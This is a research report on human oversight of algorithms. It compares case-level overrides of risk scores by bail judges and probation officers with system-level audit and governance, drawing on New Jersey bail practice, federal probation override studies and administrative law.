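# Human override of single algorithmic decisions versus human audit of the whole system

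## Two kinds of human oversight: single decisions and whole systems

Human oversight of an algorithm is the work people do to keep an automated system from causing error or harm. Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and employers use algorithms to score people and cases, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight where the stakes are high. Oversight covers two powers. The first is an official's power to reject the algorithm's output in a single case. The second is someone else's power to decide what the algorithm should aim at, check its results over thousands of cases, or stop using it. Researchers have studied the first power closely and often find that officials who depart from a score make less accurate predictions than the score does. Whether that finding applies to the second power is a separate question. Bail hearings in the US state of New Jersey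 involve both powers.

### One hearing, two desks

Under a reform law that New Jersey passed in 2014, court staff run a risk assessment on eligible defendants soon after arrest. The assessment is a scoring rule that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. The state uses the Public Safety Assessment, which, according to a public brochure from New Jersey Courts, draws on facts such as age, the current charge, pending charges, prior convictions and missed court dates. It produces a score of up to 6 for failure to appear, another of up to 6 for new criminal activity, and a separate yes-or-no flag for violence.

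To turn scores into a recommendation, the courts need a decision framework, a written rule that also uses other facts, such as the charge. The version in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Suppose a defendant faces an indictable charge (roughly, a felony), triggers none of the framework's special rules, and scores 5 on both scales. The framework recommends release on the strictest terms available: a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week, plus electronic monitoring or home detention. If the failure-to-appear score were 6, the recommendation would be "No Release Recommended". The line between 5 and 6 is a cutoff, the score above which the system recommends a different action. The charge can also change the recommendation. If the defendant with two fives is charged under the No Early Release Act, a statute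 on serious violent crime, step 10 adds one level of severity and the recommendation becomes no release, even though the risk scores are the same.

The judge who receives this recommendation may reject it. Only a judge can decide on release and its conditions, and a judge may order detention until trial only if the prosecutor asks for it. According to the New Jersey Courts' summary of *State v. Mercedes*, a 2018 ruling, the recommendation is one item that a court "may take into account", along with the offence, the weight of the evidence and the defendant's history. A year earlier, in *State v. C.W.*, an appeals court rejected the argument that a recommendation to detain creates a presumption against release that the defendant must overcome. That argument concerned the default, which is the outcome that applies unless the decision-maker actively departs from it. For most defendants in New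 Jersey the default is release, and an unfavourable recommendation does not change it. When a judge departs from the recommendation, that is an override, and the share of cases in which judges do so is the override rate.

The second kind of oversight applies to the whole system rather than to one defendant's case. New Jersey law, reproduced in Justia's *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022), requires the Administrative Director of the Courts to set up and maintain the programme that carries out pretrial risk assessments. In 2017, New Jersey Courts announced that the Director's office had proposed changes to the rules that turn assessments into release recommendations. In 2022, the legislature amended the reform law to deal with certain gun crimes, and the state Supreme Court updated the framework to match. The Administrative Director, Glenn Grant, issued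 the new version to the courts in *Criminal Justice Reform* (2022). Such a change alters the recommendation in every later case of the same type, without anyone overriding it.

The office also reports to the governor and the legislature. Grant's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2019 has a separate section on the tool's performance, beside the figures on new criminal activity and court appearance. The usual test of performance is validation, which checks whether scores match what later happened across many past cases. Validation has a known weakness that statisticians call selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if a judge released them.

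In case-level oversight, a person such as a judge reviews the algorithm's output in one decision and approves it, changes it, or refers the case to someone else. In system-level oversight, people set the objective, the cutoffs and the rules of use, audit results over many cases, and decide whether to deploy, change or withdraw the system. A judge can release a defendant but cannot change the cutoff, which is set by an office that cannot release anyone. System-level power can be divided among several bodies. In New Jersey, the legislature wrote some of the charge rules, the Supreme Court adopted the framework, and the administrators run the assessments and count the results.

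### Layers, gates and switches

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), written by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, divides human oversight more finely, into at least three layers. It defines oversight as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Its measure of effectiveness is whether harms become less likely and less severe. The paper illustrates the layers with a hospital example in which an AI tool reads head scans and flags possible bleeding.

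- Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist sees that the tool has marked a healthy scan and corrects the report.
- Systemic oversight acts on the tool or on the way people use it. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change; a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups; a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it handles badly.
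- Compliance oversight enforces law and contracts. A compliance officer who reads patient reports can order the developers to retrain the model.

Real-time oversight is the same as case-level oversight, and the other two layers belong to the system level. The two levels are separated mostly because their overseers can see different things. If a tool misses bleeding somewhat more often in one group of patients, the radiologist may find nothing to object to in any single scan, and the pattern appears only when someone adds up the cases. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about group fairness, which overseers have to monitor across many decisions. The layers also inform each other. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake can report it upwards, and in many organisations such reports will be among the first signs that a system needs changing.

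Overseers at every layer can fail because they lack the information, miss it, misread it, have no authority to act on it, or have no workable way to act in the time available. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation gives people the responsibility without the means, the result is an illusion of control. Their framework maps roles, and they offer no measurements of harm avoided. They filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

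People assigned to oversee an AI system tend to check individual decisions even when that suits the task badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred to learn where the AI was strong or weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These are participants' own reports from a few workshops on interface design, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches more errors. However, using a system's known weaknesses to choose which decisions to check is a small step towards overseeing the whole system.

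Some rules go further and require a person's approval before any output takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this does not make the person an overseer. They ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could come out, the person's role is constitutive, like a gate, as when a computer acts only once a human approves. If the process would finish anyway but the person can step in to stop or change it, the role is corrective, like a switch, as when a computer acts unless a human vetoes within a set time. The two roles may feel nearly identical to the person at the screen. For Baum and Laux, only the corrective role can count as human oversight, and only if the person has the preparation and real capacity to intervene. An employee who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is part of the decision process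 rather than an overseer of it.

One of their own examples of the constitutive role is a judge who has a risk score when deciding on parole or a sentence. The New Jersey judge fits too, since there is no release order without a judge. Corrective power over the tool lies mainly with the people who oversee the whole system. They may review logs or audits after the event and change how the system behaves from then on, or set limits on its behaviour in advance. Both give them control over the process, but neither can change a decision that has already taken effect.

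Case-level oversight here includes both judges and operators with a veto, which makes it a broader term than Baum and Laux would allow. Their distinction matters when interpreting override rates. A judge has to act to follow a recommendation, whereas an operator with a veto follows it by doing nothing. A 5 per cent override rate could therefore mean that judges considered the recommendations and agreed with most of them, or that no operator was checking them.

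Baum and Laux accept that sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person who already makes the decision. To address this, they propose placing an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer and designing tools that reveal disagreements between the operator and an outside benchmark. Like the three-layer framework, their design proposal still needs testing.

### An older dispute in benefit agencies

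Lawyers were debating this choice long before agencies used machine learning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered whether constitutional due process entitles welfare recipients to an evidentiary hearing before an agency ends their payments (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2015). The Court held that it does, largely because recipients would have nothing to live on during a later appeal. Such a hearing is a case-level remedy, in which an official reviews one claimant's case and may correct that decision.

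Three years later the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the oversight of whole systems. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) noted that programmes such as Social Security and veterans' benefits handle very large numbers of claims, and that claimants often lack the money or help to appeal. It urged agencies to develop standards for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, apply them continuously, and use the results to improve. The statistics were to distinguish types of case and identify the office or even the individual adjudicator responsible, so that managers could act on them. ACUS also wanted better information on whether a claimant's resources, social status or access to representation affected the outcome.

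The recommendation was based on a report by the law professor Jerry Mashaw, who in the ACUS volume called this kind of caseload management the management side of due process. The report covered both grants and denials at every level of the claims process, with or without the opportunity for a hearing. That breadth matters because appeals can correct wrongful denials but not wrongful grants, which nobody appeals. Mashaw presented the argument to constitutional lawyers in a 1974 *Cornell Law Review* article, "The Management Side of Due Process". He reasoned that hearings protect only the claimants who ask for them, so an agency that owes everyone accuracy, fairness and timeliness also owes them quality control over the whole caseload.

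Many agencies have since set up quality assurance programmes. ACUS's *Recommendation 2021-10* (2021) distinguishes them from appeals because correcting errors in individual cases is not their main concern, although ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* defines a quality assurance system as one that deals with both individual and systemic problems. For decades, however, hardly anyone outside the agencies studied whether the programmes worked. Mashaw's argument for system-level control is logically strong, but empirical support for it came late and is limited.

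There is also a reason to keep individual hearings that is unrelated to accuracy. In *Binary Governance*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2019) identifies three concerns about algorithmic decisions, which are that they treat people as objects, that nobody has to justify them, and that they contain errors and bias. Quality control can address errors and bias, but it does little for a person who wants to know why a machine turned her down and to respond. Kaminski concludes that no single form of regulation is enough. She proposes combining individual due process rights with systemic regulation, in which governments and companies develop and monitor the rules together. She finds this combination in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but concedes that its two parts sometimes conflict. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, which she wrote with Gianclaudio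 Malgieri, examines one tool that might join them, the risk assessment that the GDPR requires of organisations before they begin certain kinds of data processing.

### What override studies leave open

A typical override study compares the accuracy of a person's predictions with that of a score, taking the objective, the cutoff and the decision framework as given. It can show that judges estimate the risk of a missed court date less accurately than a formula does, but not whether a missed court date was the right thing to predict or whether the cutoff belongs between 5 and 6. Those are system-level choices, as is the decision to narrow or abolish the right to override in response to the study.

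The findings on overrides may still have some bearing on audits. Auditors have their own blind spots and face political pressure, and they may know less about the individual cases than the judge does. The data they audit come from decisions that judges have already made. An audit can also become a formality, just as signing off on a single decision can. But auditors have a different task. A judge has to predict one person's future and may never learn whether the prediction was right, while an auditor counts what happened to thousands of people and can repeat the audit the next year. If that difference is what matters, we can infer little about audits from poor overrides, and there is a case for moving responsibility for oversight from the official using the algorithm to the institution, as the policy scholar Ben Green has proposed for government algorithms.

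The nine cases in this report range from probation offices to AI agents. In each, it matters who had power over single decisions and who had power over the whole system, what anyone measured, and whether the people with power over the whole system used it once they had the results.

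## Parole and probation officers who override risk scores

Probation officers supervise people serving a sentence in the community, and parole officers supervise people after prison. Many of them use a risk assessment to decide how closely to watch each person, and most of these tools let the officer choose a different level. When an agency records the original score, the officer's change and any later arrest, researchers can compare how well the two levels predicted arrest. In most studies that have done this, the original level predicted better.

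### How a risk level changes

Officers in the US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes. The officer scores 15 items about the person's criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four levels: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). The level guides how much time the officer spends on that person. In the 2016 data, officers made about one contact a month with each person at the low level and more than three with each person at the high level.

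Suppose a man scores 5 and his officer thinks this understates the danger. She can move him to any higher level if a supervisor approves. His score stays at 5, but if she chooses the high level she will supervise him much as she would someone who scored 13. She can also move a high scorer down, but only 2 per cent of the federal officers' overrides in the study went downwards.

Federal officers can make a policy override or a discretionary one. A policy override covers four categories listed in the judiciary's policy manual: people convicted of sex offences, people with a persistent pattern of violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. A discretionary override covers any other reason, and the officer must justify it in writing. Officers gave a reason from one of the four policy categories for 45 per cent of the 3,121 overrides they filed as discretionary,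 and Cohen and colleagues reclassified these as policy overrides before their analysis.

In a discretionary override, the officer makes a judgement about one person. In a policy override, the officer applies a decision by central officials that a whole category of people may need special treatment, so the override carries out a system-level choice in a single case. The provision for sex offences had by far the largest effect. Federal policy recommended that officers start people convicted of sex offences at the high level, investigate how dangerous each one was, and lower the level for those who posed less risk. In the 2016 study, officers overrode the score for 77 per cent of people convicted of sex offences and 5 per cent of those convicted of drug offences.

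### The broken leg

The usual justification for overrides is that no formula can cover everything. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and mostly favoured the statistics. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the formula.

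In Meehl's example, a broken leg justifies departing from the formula because it is nearly decisive and the formula leaves it out. The formula leaves it out because too few professors in the data had broken legs for anyone to estimate the effect. A probation officer might see a similar case in a man with a long record and a high risk score who has had a stroke and cannot leave his bed. Meehl did not think such cases were common. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

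Federal officers' written reasons for overrides suggest that few of them had found an important fact that the score missed. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, coded the reasons for 11,502 discretionary overrides. Substance abuse was the most common, at 25 per cent, followed by non-compliance at 12 per cent and criminal history at 10 per cent. The PCRA already measures all three. More than half of the reasons concerned something already in the score, so a drug problem might raise a person's score and then be counted again in the override. In another 9 per cent of cases the officer cited location monitoring, such as an electronic tag, which makes more work for the officer but is not evidence that the person is more dangerous.

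### Accuracy before and after an override

An early large study from Ontario, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), examined the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a widely used tool that combines risk factors with needs such as treatment. The sample included 1,905 people convicted of sex offences and more than 24,000 convicted of other crimes. According to the literature review in Cohen and colleagues (2020), officers overrode the score for 35 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. They raised the risk level for about 15 per cent of the whole sample and lowered it for under 2 per cent. The adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones. In 2015 the same researchers compared Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people and found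 that overrides significantly reduced accuracy in both groups. The two samples are so similar in size that they probably overlap, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

The 2016 federal study followed 58,524 people for 12 months after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the score in 9.4 per cent of cases. People whom officers moved to a higher risk level were rearrested at almost the same rate as people with similar scores that officers did not override, which suggests that the officers had not spotted danger that the score missed.

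| Level according to the score | Rearrest rate where the officer kept the level | Rearrest rate where the officer raised it to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | not applicable |

Officers treated 1,272 low scorers as high-risk, and 4 per cent of them were rearrested, compared with 32 per cent of people who scored high. The few downward overrides were more accurate. Of the 20 people whom officers moved from moderate to low/moderate, 10 per cent were rearrested, close to the rate for their new level, but that is only two people.

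The 2020 study extended the federal data to 259,571 people and two years of arrests. Officers had overridden 10.6 per cent of the scores. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among the people with overrides, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the adjusted ones.

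Most of that loss came from the provision for sex offences. Officers moved 93 per cent of that group to the high level, which combined people whose original levels had rearrest rates of 7, 16 and 25 per cent. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so the adjusted level predicted rearrest little better than chance. For discretionary overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers' judgements about individuals therefore also reduced accuracy, but much less than applying the sex offence category did. These figures cover only people with overrides. The other nine-tenths of the caseload kept their original levels, so the overall loss was smaller.

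Caution explains some of this, since an officer has more to fear if someone she rated low commits a serious crime than if someone she rated high does not reoffend. But it cannot explain all of it. In 2018, Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent studied 3,646 people in Canada who were also assessed with the LS/CMI. Overrides were rarer there (6.5 per cent, or 237 people), and officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93. The AUC for those 237 people still fell. This evidence is weaker, because a few dozen arrests either way can change a figure based on 237 cases.

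Studies of other tools have also mostly found that overrides make predictions worse. In a small Canadian study of young people from 2016, officers overrode the score for 74 per cent of those with sex offences and 42 per cent of the rest, always upwards, and predictions got worse in both groups. An Ohio study from 2015, with a weighted sample of 11,008 young people and an override rate of 7 per cent, found a decline in accuracy too small to be statistically significant. Rocque's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, a study of 650 people with sex offences who left Minnesota prisons in 2012, found that staff judgement made predictions of sexual reoffending significantly worse. Officers may raise levels for sex offences because they fear that outcome, which a count of all arrests would mostly miss. The LS/CMI's publisher,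 MHS, also accepts in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that overrides lower accuracy, though it sells the score and so has some interest in that conclusion.

The federal comparison may be flawed because officers supervised the overridden people more closely, which may have prevented some crimes. Low scorers moved to the high level had 3.1 contacts a month, almost as many as true high scorers, and 55 per cent of all overridden low scorers received treatment under a probation-office contract, against 10 per cent of other low scorers. If the extra attention worked, the officers could have been right about the danger even though the arrest records don't show it. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues dismissed this possibility because the overall rearrest rate of the overridden group was 15 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover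 the same 27,480 people, so they would match whether or not supervision had prevented any crimes. The 2016 figures are better evidence against the possibility. To explain them, extra supervision would have had to lower the rearrest rate at each of three levels to almost exactly the rate among people with similar scores who received no extra attention, which is possible but unlikely.

All of these results describe past practice. The federal data end in July 2017, when the courts changed how the PCRA sets supervision levels and added an assessment of violence.

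### A worked example

In an invented example, an agency supervises 1,000 people, of whom 160 will reoffend. Its tool flags the 200 with the highest scores for close supervision, and 80 of them reoffend. Officers add 50 others whom they consider dangerous, and 6 of those reoffend. Had the agency instead added the 50 people with the next-highest scores, 12 of them would have reoffended.

| List | People flagged | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Reoffenders missed |
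|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 200 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Tool plus the officers' 50 | 250 | 86 | 164 | 74 |
| Tool plus the next 50 by score | 250 | 92 | 158 | 68 |

The officers caught 6 more reoffenders than the tool alone, but adding names to a list can never reduce the number it catches. In a fair comparison, with 250 names on each list, the score catches 6 more reoffenders than the officers. The officers did hardly better than chance, since 80 of the 800 people the tool had not flagged reoffended, and 50 names drawn at random from that group would have included about 5 of them.

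Whether the agency should flag 250 people at all depends on *k*, the harm of missing a reoffender divided by the harm of supervising someone closely for nothing. For simplicity, this assumes that close supervision prevents the offence. Adding the next 50 people by score catches 12 more reoffenders and needlessly burdens 38 people, so it is worth doing only if 12*k* is greater than 38, or *k* is above about 3.2. Adding the officers' 50 catches 6 more reoffenders and needlessly burdens 44 people, so *k* must be above about 7.3.

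If *k* is 2, the agency should have stopped at 200, and both longer lists are mistakes. If *k* is 5, it should lower the cutoff, but the officers' additions are worse than keeping the original list. If *k* is 10, the officers' additions improve the original list, even though the officers chose less accurately than the score would have. The arrest data are the same in all three cases and cannot be used to determine *k*, because *k* expresses how much the agency cares about each kind of error.

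The comparison between officers and the score also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose that 5 of the officers' 6 reoffenders committed violent crimes, while 10 of the 12 whom the score would have added were shoplifters. An agency that mainly wants to prevent violence would then prefer the officers' list, which has 5 violent reoffenders to the score's 2, even though it has fewer reoffenders in total. The federal data did not show this reversal. When Cohen and colleagues counted only violent arrests in 2016, low scorers whom officers had moved to the high level had the same rate, 0.6 per cent, as low scorers whose level officers had not changed. But finding this out required a decision to count violence separately. Arrests also reflect where police look and what they choose to enforce, and an offence that nobody reports never enters the data.

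### What the studies hold fixed

In an override study, the items, weights, outcome and usually the cutoffs are fixed, because comparing the accuracy of the officer and the score requires a common standard. Choosing them is system-level work, so a poor record on overrides is not evidence of how well people do that work.

The AUC depends only on how the levels rank people. If the courts had required twice as many monthly contacts at every level and arrests had stayed the same, the AUC would not have changed, although the system would have treated everyone on supervision differently. A policymaker can therefore learn little from an AUC of 0.67 about whether the levels are too harsh or too lenient.

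Some overrides also look worse than they are because the study counts them as predictions of arrest when the officers had another purpose. An officer might raise a man's supervision level because his electronic tag takes up hours of her week and the system gives her no better place to record that workload. Counting her override as a failed prediction hides this design problem, which a manager could fix by using separate scales for risk and hours.

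Overrides for drug problems could be handled in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers who cite substance abuse think the PCRA gives it too little weight. Someone with the data could test whether the officers are right by giving the item more weight and checking whether predictions improve. If they did, the new weight would apply to every later case. A single override doesn't change the formula, even if the officer is right.

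Designers can also change how well people work with a tool. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a company that designs a recommendation algorithm and a manager who makes each hiring decision. The company sets the costs of rejecting a good worker and of hiring a bad one, but the manager may have different goals and may know things about the applicant that the algorithm does not include. The manager may therefore depart from a recommendation because of better information or a different goal, as well as by mistake.

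They tested the idea in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With its help, they did better than unaided participants and better than any of the algorithms alone. People with algorithms don't usually come out best. In a review that they cite, they did so in only 16 of 53 papers that compared people, algorithms and people with algorithms. Hypothetical hiring decisions in a web survey are very different from supervising someone on parole, but the result gives a reason to treat a poor override record as specific to officers using a particular tool. A different design might change that record.

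The studies can inform the system-level decision of whether officers may override scores at all, but they do not settle it, because a ban would change the behaviour they measured. Federal officers fill in the PCRA themselves. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues warned that officers without an override might inflate item scores to reach the level they want, or supervise people more intensively than their level requires. The score could then become less accurate. The researchers recommended that officers keep the power and use it sparingly. Nobody had established how often officers should use it, and the suggested ceilings, which ranged from 10 per cent of cases down to 2 or 3 per cent, came from the tools' developers. Overrides can also be the first sign that a tool is broken, as they were in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discussed later.

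### Are committees any better?

One objection is that the people who choose outcomes and cutoffs have no better judgment than the people who apply them. If fear of sex offences leads an officer to distrust a low score, the officials who write the rules may share that fear, and their rules will apply it to thousands of cases.

The federal data support this objection more than they support the officials. The provision for sex offences was a system-level decision, and it produced the largest loss of accuracy in the 2020 study. It rested on an unproven belief that a general tool would not work for this group, and on a wish to err on the side of caution. In its defence, federal policy intended the high level as a starting point until the officer had investigated, and both federal studies looked at first assessments, so some of these people may have moved down later. But officers had already had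 the chance to sort them, and by the time of measurement had put nearly all of them in one category. The provision is also the only case where override studies test a system-level choice, so they do have some bearing on system-level oversight.

Supervisor approval did not help much either. A supervisor had to approve every federal override, including discretionary ones, but the AUC still fell. Committees that review single cases may have the same problem, since they would be doing the officer's task with more people.

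Defenders of system-level oversight can cite Robyn Dawes's 1979 article "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making". Dawes argued that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding the relevant information than at combining it. An expert may know that prior arrests and unemployment both matter, and in which direction, but weigh them inconsistently from one case to the next. A formula that adds up the variables the expert chose, even with equal weights, often predicts better than the expert does. On this view, people should choose the variables and let a formula combine them, and officers who override a score are doing the combining themselves, which people do badly.

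One of his examples comes close to the work of a committee. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and people were arguing over which existing one to buy. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets separately for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree how much each of these mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously.

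Dawes's evidence does not show that committees will do well just because their job is to select. He was mostly concerned with choosing predictors for an outcome that people had already agreed on, such as a student's grades. A committee choosing whether to predict rearrest, violent rearrest or a missed appointment has no later result against which to check its choice. In Denver the three aims were given, and nobody tested whether they were the right ones. The federal provision for sex offences is a counterexample on predictors too, because officials picked a category that did not identify people at high risk of rearrest.

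Groups have weaknesses too. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students information about candidates for a student office. When each student received a different part of the information favouring the best candidate, the groups often failed to combine it and chose someone else. A governance committee with a lawyer, a statistician and a former probation officer is supposed to pool knowledge that is divided in this way.

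A committee, like an auditor, sees the results of many cases. An officer who puts a low scorer on close supervision and sees no arrest cannot tell whether her supervision worked or he was never dangerous, so the outcome seems to confirm her decision either way. The federal studies supplied the comparison she lacks, and they were also a form of system-level oversight. All three researchers on the 2016 paper and two of the four on the 2020 paper worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts and were checking how their own institution used its tool.

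This checking led the judiciary to change its policy. Related research by the same office had shown that the PCRA did predict general and violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offences, and that many of them had lower rearrest rates than the supervised population as a whole. By 2020, officers had to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning these people a supervision level. The correction was slow, since electronic records of overrides begin in August 2012 and officers were still applying the old policy when the 2020 study's data ended in July 2017. The study did not cover the new policy, so Cohen and colleagues could not say whether officers now sort this group any better.

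## What happens to accuracy when bail judges override

Researchers could compare probation officers' overrides with the original scores because people on supervision stay in the community whatever level the officer chooses, and their arrests are recorded. Bail decisions are harder to check because courts see outcomes only for the people a judge released, a problem called selective labels.

Two 2025 studies used different methods and reached results that seem to conflict. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and concluded that the algorithm on its own did worse than the judge.

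### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, and 13 of the 80 fail, meaning they miss a court date or commit a new crime. To test whether the risk score would have chosen better, a researcher picks the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge released 70 of them, and 9 of those failed. The judge detained the other ten, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. Depending on those ten, the score's list would have produced anywhere from 9 to 19 failures, compared with the judge's 13.

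The ten may not resemble the seventy, because the judge detained them for a reason. If she noticed real signs of danger, the ten were riskier, and assuming the two groups are alike makes the score look better than it is. The researcher cannot tell how good her reasons were without the missing outcomes. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues filled the gaps in their own data with the best case and then with the worst. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

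### Sixty-two judges on a rota

The data come from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the US to give bail judges a risk score. The city built the tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a 6 for new criminal activity leads to a recommendation to detain. The tool recommended detention in about 16 per cent of the 37,855 cases, which run from October 2016 to March 2020. The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and details that the scores leave out, such as the defendant's address, a full description of the charge and any warning from a pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12 per cent of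 the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

The law in this city allows a bail judge to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so the researchers can evaluate judges by a standard the judges are supposed to share. At a sentencing hearing, a judge may also weigh other aims, so a higher reoffending rate would not show that the judge had made a mistake.

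The court's rota helps solve the problem of missing outcomes. About 60 judges covered the court day and night, and a defendant arrested at a given time and place came before whoever was on duty. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because chance decided which judge a defendant got, even though there was no formal lottery. Angelova and colleagues checked that, within the same shift and period, different judges had defendants with similar recorded characteristics. If one judge's released defendants then got into more trouble than another's, the difference probably came from the judges' choices and luck.

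If a judge released every defendant whom the algorithm recommended for release, her records would show the misconduct rate for that whole group, including the people stricter judges would have detained. Because defendants are assigned to judges by chance, the same rate should hold for this group in other judges' caseloads. When no judge is that lenient, the researchers plot a point for each judge, with the share of the group she released on one axis and the share of those released who committed misconduct on the other. They then draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent, which gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for the group. The same method gives 14.7 per cent for all defendants.

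The researchers repeat this for a series of cutoffs, from one that would release just under 70 per cent of defendants to one that would release everybody. Joining the results gives a curve of the misconduct to expect at any release rate in that range if the court released defendants strictly in order of their scores.

The last step compares each judge with the curve at her own release rate:

Δ = (misconduct among the defendants she released) − (misconduct on the curve at the same release rate)

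If Δ is above zero, the judge did worse than the score. A judge who agrees with the score about who is risky but prefers to release more people lands on the curve, so her Δ is zero. She often overrides the recommendation, but only because she would set the cutoff elsewhere. Δ differs from zero only when she ranks people differently. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so the researchers correct for chance when they count how many judges did better or worse than the score.

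### Nine judges in ten

After that correction, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had released the same number of people by the algorithm's score, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than a lottery. A lottery releases a random sample of defendants, so its expected misconduct rate, 14.7 per cent here, is the same however many people it releases.

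The 90 per cent figure is more precise than the lottery result. Its standard error is 6.1 points, compared with 14.1 for the lottery result. By the usual rule of thumb, the true value lies within about two standard errors, so the lottery share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all the judges. The 90 and 10 per cent figures appear in a December 2022 draft, the 2023 working paper and the 2025 article. The 69 and 2.4 figures come from the 2023 version, though the 2025 article's abstract still reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

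Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges had other aims. A judge who worries more about violence than missed court dates could look careless only because she has different priorities. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse was at least 74 per cent in every group when the researchers split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. It rose to 95 per cent when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model.

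These figures all describe a judge's whole set of releases, and the method does not mark each override as right or wrong. The judges could also see the score, and they responded to it. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The study therefore does not show how the same judges would have done without a score.

### What the better judges do

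The researchers classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise, so the high-skill group probably includes a few judges who did not beat the algorithm. Even so, that group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

High-skill judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, party, gender and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. The researchers conclude that the groups differed in how they used information that the score leaves out.

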